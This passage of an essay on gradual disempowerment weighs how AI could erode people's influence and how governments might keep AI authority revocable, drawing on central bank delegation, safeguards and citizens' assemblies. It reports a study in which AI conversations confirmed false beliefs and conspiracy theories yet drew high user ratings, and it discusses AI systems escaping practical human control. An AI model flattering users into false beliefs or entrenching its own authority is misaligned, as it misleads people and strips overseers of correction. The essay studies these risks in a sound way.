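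Users gave the risky conversations a thumbs up more often than average. Ratings were also above average when people seemed to have actually adopted false beliefs, but much lower when people had acted against their values, which they often said they regretted. People complained about harm they could see, and someone who is grateful to an AI for confirming a conspiracy theory sees no reason to complain.

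This is only indirect evidence for gradual disempowerment. By the researchers' definition, even a prisoner counts as empowered if he sees his situation accurately and acts on his own values. The study therefore can't show whether people are losing influence over employers or governments. Sharma and colleagues suggest a possible connection: people working with AI may outcompete people working alone. If the AI's values shaped what those teams produced, work could drift away from what people want before AI had replaced anyone. Nobody has yet shown this happening.

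### Kind AI, rich aristocrats and secure voters

If engineers can build AI that reliably cares about people, w will stay high no matter how little people's work is worth. *Gradual disempowerment*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists the related objection that advanced AI would help people solve these problems if they avoided the other dangers of AI.

Kulveit and colleagues answer that AI can follow its instructions perfectly and still disempower people. One system might maximise a company's profits and another might win elections for a politician, with neither looking after the public. This is a good answer about obedient AI, but it is weaker against AI that cares about people in general, which might refuse to help or warn the public. However, companies and governments competing for money or power might choose a more obedient AI instead. People would also have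 to hope that every later version was as kind as the first, because they could do nothing if it wasn't.

Britain's landed aristocrats lost control of the country but stayed comfortable. Industrialists overtook them economically during the nineteenth century, and the House of Lords lost its veto over most laws in 1911. Many aristocratic families still stayed rich, and the Duke of Westminster remains among the wealthiest people in the country. This history offers some reassurance that displaced groups can live well. It also supports the lesson Kulveit and colleagues draw from it, citing Beren Millidge, that owning capital does not preserve power during rapid technological growth.

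Other groups did worse. Japan introduced conscription in 1873 and no longer needed the samurai as soldiers. Three years later the government replaced their stipends with bonds, and its conscripts defeated the samurai who rebelled. Many former samurai prospered as officials and businessmen, but others became poor. The Russian nobility lost its land after the revolution of 1917, and many of its members were killed or fled.

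The British aristocrats also shared basic interests with the industrialists who overtook them. Both groups wanted secure property, healthy food and a peaceful country, so laws that protected the industrialists protected the aristocrats too. People might lack this advantage under AI, because AI systems might need none of these things, although the systems' owners still would.

People might also keep their votes and property. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments in democracies court them because they vote. If everyone owned shares in AI companies, they could live well without a wage and still influence the economy through what they bought. Norway's experience with oil suggests that such rights can survive when a state receives a lot of money with little effort, at least if the rights were established first.

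But a right needs somebody to enforce it. If a government cancelled an election today, judges, officials and soldiers might refuse to cooperate, and most Norwegians still have work and taxes to withhold. Under complete automation, everyone would be in the pensioners' position, with no working majority to defend them. AI police could in principle obey the courts more reliably than human officers do, but that would depend on who controlled their instructions. Votes and property would therefore protect people only if the government of the day did not have sole control of the machines that enforce those rights.

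### Noticing in time

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a process in which each change makes the next more likely and meets hardly any resistance. He thinks people would interpret these changes and organise against them. He borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. He also expects the conflict to start before the most advanced AI arrives, because people act on what they expect, just as a rumour can ruin a sound bank if enough customers believe it and withdraw their money.

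The public quarrel over handover in 2026 supports Jedlička's criticism, since it broke out before anyone had handed over a government. If he is right, a smooth slide into powerlessness is less likely, but resistance could still fail. A country that limited AI might fall behind one that did not, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, and its own companies would then press it to drop the limits. Resistance also works best while people's work is still valuable and soldiers are still human, which may be before most people see a need to resist.

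Good results make it harder to see why people need to keep the power to withdraw consent. 80,000 Hours observes that the first people to rely on AI succeed. A financial firm makes more money with AI traders, a politician wins with AI advisers, and their rivals copy them. Later, a company's board overrules its AI, and the share price collapses because the AI's strategy was better. Officials discover that they don't understand the systems behind a public service well enough to change it. At each step, following the AI's advice may have been the better choice.

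Citizens would have even less warning. In the model, they get the same services with some automation as with little, but the ruler's reasons for providing them outweigh the cost by 5 instead of 30. Citizens surveyed would be just as satisfied, or more so if AI had improved the services. Satisfied people don't strike, so their answers to questions about trust and satisfaction, like those in the Chinese surveys, would not reveal that a strike had become useless.

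*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which people are numerous and prosperous and keep formal authority, but no longer have any real influence. It counts this loss as permanent only if they have also lost any realistic way to regain that influence. By that definition, a country could depend heavily on AI and still be able to recover, but it may not find out whether it can until it tries. For example, its parliament might vote to bring back human tax inspectors and then discover that nobody has trained as one for twenty years.

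## Ways to keep AI authority revocable

A parliament that replaces its tax inspectors with AI, but may later want human inspectors again, has to plan for that while it still employs some. Democracies have some experience delegating decisions to unelected experts while keeping the power to take those decisions back. Central banks are the best-known case. Governments gave them control of interest rates largely because they expected better results.

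### Why Britain let its central bank decide

Until 1997 the chancellor, Britain's finance minister, set interest rates. A chancellor facing an election has a motive to cut them, because a cut helps employment quickly and raises prices later. Businesses and unions that expect this put up prices and wages in advance, so even a chancellor who sincerely promises low inflation may not achieve it. They are more likely to believe that promise from officials who don't stand for election.

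Britain moved in stages towards letting the Bank of England set interest rates. According to the Bank's 2007 speech *Central banking and political economy*, in the early 1990s the government announced an inflation target, and the Bank began publishing its forecasts and its advice to the chancellor. For several years before the Bank had the power to set rates, people could therefore compare its advice with what happened.

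The Bank's freedom is still limited. The government sets the inflation target, currently 2 per cent, and the Bank decides only how to reach it. A committee of nine votes on interest rates and publishes its reasons. Ministers choose most of the members, who serve fixed terms, and the governor has to explain large misses in an open letter. In an emergency the Treasury can direct the Bank on interest rates for a limited period, and Parliament can change or repeal the law at any time.

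### Tucker's conditions for delegation

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, came to think that too much government power lay in unelected hands. In a lecture on his book, Tucker (2018), in *Unelected Power*, argued that expertise is necessary for independent power but does not justify it, because experts could simply publish their advice and leave the decision to a politician. He would let elected politicians give up day-to-day control only under three conditions:

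- The public broadly agrees on the purpose.
- Politicians would find it hard to make a believable promise to pursue that purpose.
- The work involves no big choices about who gets what or about society's basic values. Taxes and social security fail this test.

The legislature should then set a clear objective after public debate. The agency should make decisions by a vote of several people, publish the principles it will follow, and disclose enough information for legislators to decide whether to keep, amend or repeal the arrangement.

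A vague objective does not constrain the institution pursuing it. Tucker (2020), in *Central Banking and the Rule of Law*, contrasts a specific inflation target, which a central bank can visibly miss, with "price stability and full employment", which lets the bank justify almost any outcome. He also wants legislators to understand what they have delegated. Most could explain to a voter why low inflation is useful, but he doubts they could explain the formulas some economists want to write into law.

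The European Central Bank (ECB) is an exception to his rule that an elected assembly should be able to take the power back. Its mandate is in a treaty that can be changed only if every member state agrees.

### Trust after the inflation of 2021 to 2023

Tucker thought it "foolhardy" to rely on continuously good results to sustain an institution's authority. Central banks had some very bad results soon afterwards, and British inflation passed 11 per cent in October 2022. In *Public Confidence in the Bank of England*, Garriga (2025) used the Bank's surveys to track net satisfaction, the percentage of people satisfied with how the Bank controls inflation minus the percentage dissatisfied. Net satisfaction averaged 23.9 points from 2009 to 2021 and turned negative in the second quarter of 2022.

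Public satisfaction with the Bank of England was lowest in August 2023, when inflation had already fallen a long way. In that survey, 19 per cent were satisfied and 40 per cent dissatisfied (Gulliver-Needham, *Public satisfaction with Bank of England falls to record low*). In May 2026, the Bank of England (2026) still reported net satisfaction of −2. The surveys moved online in 2020, which makes comparisons with earlier years less certain, but that change can't explain a fall that began two years later.

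Trust in the European Central Bank recovered faster. Net trust also turned negative in early 2022, but the ECB reports that it then returned to its pre-pandemic level, with 43 per cent of people in the euro area trusting the bank in late 2023 and 42 per cent not trusting it. The British survey asks about the Bank's work on inflation, so it measures something close to Easton's specific support, while the European survey asks about trust in general. The difference in results may therefore be due as much to the questions as to the institutions.

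Parliament could have taken back control of interest rates during the surge but did not. The Bank kept its authority after losing most of its public approval, probably because that authority came from a law and an elected government still supported it. An AI whose authority rested only on its record would have had no comparable support.

### Could an AI meet these conditions?

Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* points out that Tucker's principles could guide delegation far beyond finance. They would rule out a handover to an AI, since it would constantly decide who gets what. An AI that set interest rates to meet a target chosen by Parliament might pass, but one that set pension levels would fail, no matter how good its forecasts were.

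His condition about promises also weakens the argument from results. If an AI merely forecasts better than ministers do, the ministers can publish its advice and still decide for themselves. Taking the decision away from them requires another reason, such as their temptation to cut interest rates before an election.

An AI might resist that temptation well, since it needs no votes. But if a minister can rewrite its instructions overnight, its promise is no more reliable than the minister's, and if nobody can rewrite them, its authority is irrevocable. Central banks avoid both problems because changing their mandates is possible but slow and public.

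Other parts of the central banking model transfer badly to AI. Tucker thinks central bankers stick to their mandate partly because they want the respect of their peers and the public, and nobody knows whether anything similar would restrain an AI. A committee protects against one person's errors, but nine copies of the same AI would probably all make the same mistake.

### Five safeguards in a benefits office

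Suppose an AI decides a million disability claims a year. The law would limit the AI's scope by listing the decisions it may make, and its software permissions would match the list. It could approve or refuse a claim, but it could not rewrite the rules or move money to another programme.

An expiry date would end an AI's authority after, say, three years unless parliament voted to renew it. Supporters would then have to win a vote to keep the AI, instead of opponents having to win one to remove it. Britain's Parliament similarly has to pass a new act every five years to keep military law in force, a practice with roots in the Bill of Rights of 1689. It always does, because the country could hardly do without an army. An expiry date would be just as ineffective for an AI that a country couldn't do without.

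Appeals against an AI's decisions need human reviewers with the power to reverse them. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) proposes short, published deadlines for appeals, and a missed deadline would not count as a refusal. Reviewers would have guaranteed access to the records they need, including technical material about the AI, and would explain each result in the terms of a public rulebook. A public register would show how often appeals succeeded and which rules changed as a result. Appeals have limits, though. In The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, Tucker argues that judges cannot make up for a lack of democratic control.

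The office could send a random 2 per cent of claims, or 20,000 a year, to human officials so that people remained able to take over from the AI. Independent auditors would recheck a sample of all decisions without knowing whether the AI or an official had made them. Because claims were assigned at random, the difference in error rates would show how much better or worse the AI was than the officials.

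Suppose the auditors found that officials got 8 per cent of claims wrong and the AI 3 per cent. The human office would then make 1,000 more errors a year than the AI would have made on the same claims, though appeals could correct some of them. But the office would also keep about 100 officials in practice, and they could train others if the AI failed. If this prevented 200,000 wrong decisions, the office would on average prevent more errors than it caused as long as the chance of such a failure was above 0.5 per cent a year (1,000 ÷ 200,000).

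These numbers are invented, and the result would be worse in surgery, where the extra errors could kill people. Simulators may be a better way to preserve skill there. Pilots already practise emergencies in simulators. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration also urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, because constant use of the autopilot could erode their skills.

### Letting the public write an AI's principles

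The safeguards in the benefits office limit an AI from outside. An earlier proposal, *Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024), would also let citizens write the principles that shape the AI's behaviour. It builds on a method Anthropic developed, in which engineers write a list of principles in ordinary language and train the AI by rewarding answers that comply with them. Abiri objects that a company that writes such a list makes political choices for everyone else.

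Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. The political theorist Hélène Landemore writes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that a small team inside the company wrote the constitution, with input from Claude and a few outside experts. The tens of millions of people who use Claude had no part in it. A company can also revise a document it wrote alone, so even an excellent constitution of this kind gives the public no power over the AI.

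Under Abiri's plan, citizens would draft the constitution through public hearings, citizens' assemblies and online consultations. Companies would then have to use it, or have strong incentives to, when training every frontier model that operates in the jurisdiction. A small trial in 2023 suggests this is feasible. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project gathered principles from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them. Landemore reports that in some areas this model gave less biased answers than Anthropic's standard model.

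Abiri acknowledges that published principles don't reveal why an AI made a particular decision, and he assumes that the training works as its developers say. His plan also does more to control an AI's aims than its power. If citizens amended the principles, the change would take effect only once engineers had successfully retrained the AI, so people would still need a way to switch it off in the meantime.

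In his 2026 article, he adds that legislatures, public agencies and other bodies that people already recognise should set the important rules for AI, revise them on a schedule and answer petitions for change. They should also publish the rules in plain language, with a log of every change and the reasons for it.

Abiri's proposals aim at perceived legitimacy, but a finding he reports shows the danger of aiming only at that. In the experiment by Fu, Xu and Zhang, legality alone made Chinese respondents more accepting even of online censorship. Orderly rules might likewise win acceptance for an AI that nobody could control. Abiri warns against appeals and consultations that are only for show, and the register he recommends would help to expose them. If auditors found thousands of errors a year and reviewers reversed almost none, the appeals would not be working.

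### A citizens' assembly on the pace of AI

A national constitution can't control how fast companies abroad build more capable systems. Landemore wants a global process in three stages. AI models would first ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI and what it should never do, and produce a draft within months. People would then discuss and correct the draft online, with AI moderators. Finally, local and national assemblies would feed into a global citizens' assembly, which could ratify, amend or replace the text.

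The first stage would depend on the AI companies and their models. Landemore cites an *Economist* comparison that found the values of 25 leading models were often more extreme than those of the average person in the 88 countries surveyed. Weinberg (2026), of the Carnegie Endowment, argues that democratic institutions lack the capacity to govern deliberation that uses AI. The later stages are meant to correct such problems, but they would take years. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* questions the focus on temporary assemblies and gives more weight to lasting democratic publics.

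No court could enforce the result. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments often violate but which has gained influence over decades.

In September, Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, proposed a more specific task for an assembly. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) compares the AI race to a stag hunt. Hunters catch a stag if they stay together, but if any of them leaves to catch a hare, the stag escapes. All of them prefer the stag and settle for a hare only after they stop trusting the others.

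The table gives invented payoffs for a country deciding whether to slow down.

| Choice | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 6 | 6 |

If the country thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p*, slowing down is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 6. It should slow down if *p* is above 60 per cent, so trustworthy information about the rival could change its choice. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators see inside their systems. But Landemore and Tang think evaluators engaged by the companies, using the companies' own definitions of risk, won't reassure a rival government. They want an assembly to act as a witness that everyone can believe. It would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both companies and governments.

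The plan fails if racing against a rival that has slowed down is worth 12. Racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does, and no witness can help. President Trump seems to see the race this way. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that in September he rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI, wins". Landemore and Tang answer that a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including whoever holds it. An assembly could help only if governments believed that.

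*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that assemblies could also have the more modest role of setting limits on emergency powers in advance and judging afterwards whether officials acted properly. Tucker similarly wants the rules for emergencies settled beforehand, with elected politicians granting any extra powers temporarily. This matters for AI because a crisis is when a government is most likely to hand over control quickly, without thinking about how to get it back.

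### Competition, disuse and delay

Competition would make human approval of every decision the hardest safeguard to keep. Audits, expiry dates and a small human office slow down very few decisions, and a government can require them of every company in its market, so that none gains by dropping them. But it can't impose them on a foreign army, so the objection about competition is strongest in war, where a few seconds of human review might lose a battle.

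Formal powers can also lapse because nobody uses them. British monarchs can still legally refuse to approve a bill, but none has done so since 1708, and a refusal today would cause a constitutional crisis. The Treasury has never used its emergency power over interest rates, though it still employs economists who could advise on a rate. A government would need to practise replacing an AI regularly. Once a year, it could switch off the AI that administers benefits in a randomly chosen region for a week, let officials run the service, and publish how long the takeover took and what went wrong. If the officials couldn't cope, the country would find out while it could still train more officials.

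The objection to delay is that people lose out or even die while they wait for benefits that AI could have brought. Sam Altman has said the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and for people having agency. Austin (2026) replies in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. In five national polls in 2026, 55 to 77 per cent of Americans said AI was moving too fast or should slow down, though Hendrix notes that each poll used a different question. These answers don't show how many medical advances people would give up for more caution.

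Tucker counts lost welfare as a harm when politicians keep control of a task that could meet his conditions, but he calls political control "sensible" when the task can't meet them. On that reasoning, the harm from delay is a good argument for testing AI sooner on tasks such as drug doses and for building the safeguards quickly, but a weak argument for removing them. Keeping AI's authority revocable need not delay a cancer drug, since designing one is, in Amodei's terms, a task and not government. In the benefits office, keeping the power to take over would mean 1,000 extra errors a year, before appeals, and paying the salaries of about 100 officials.
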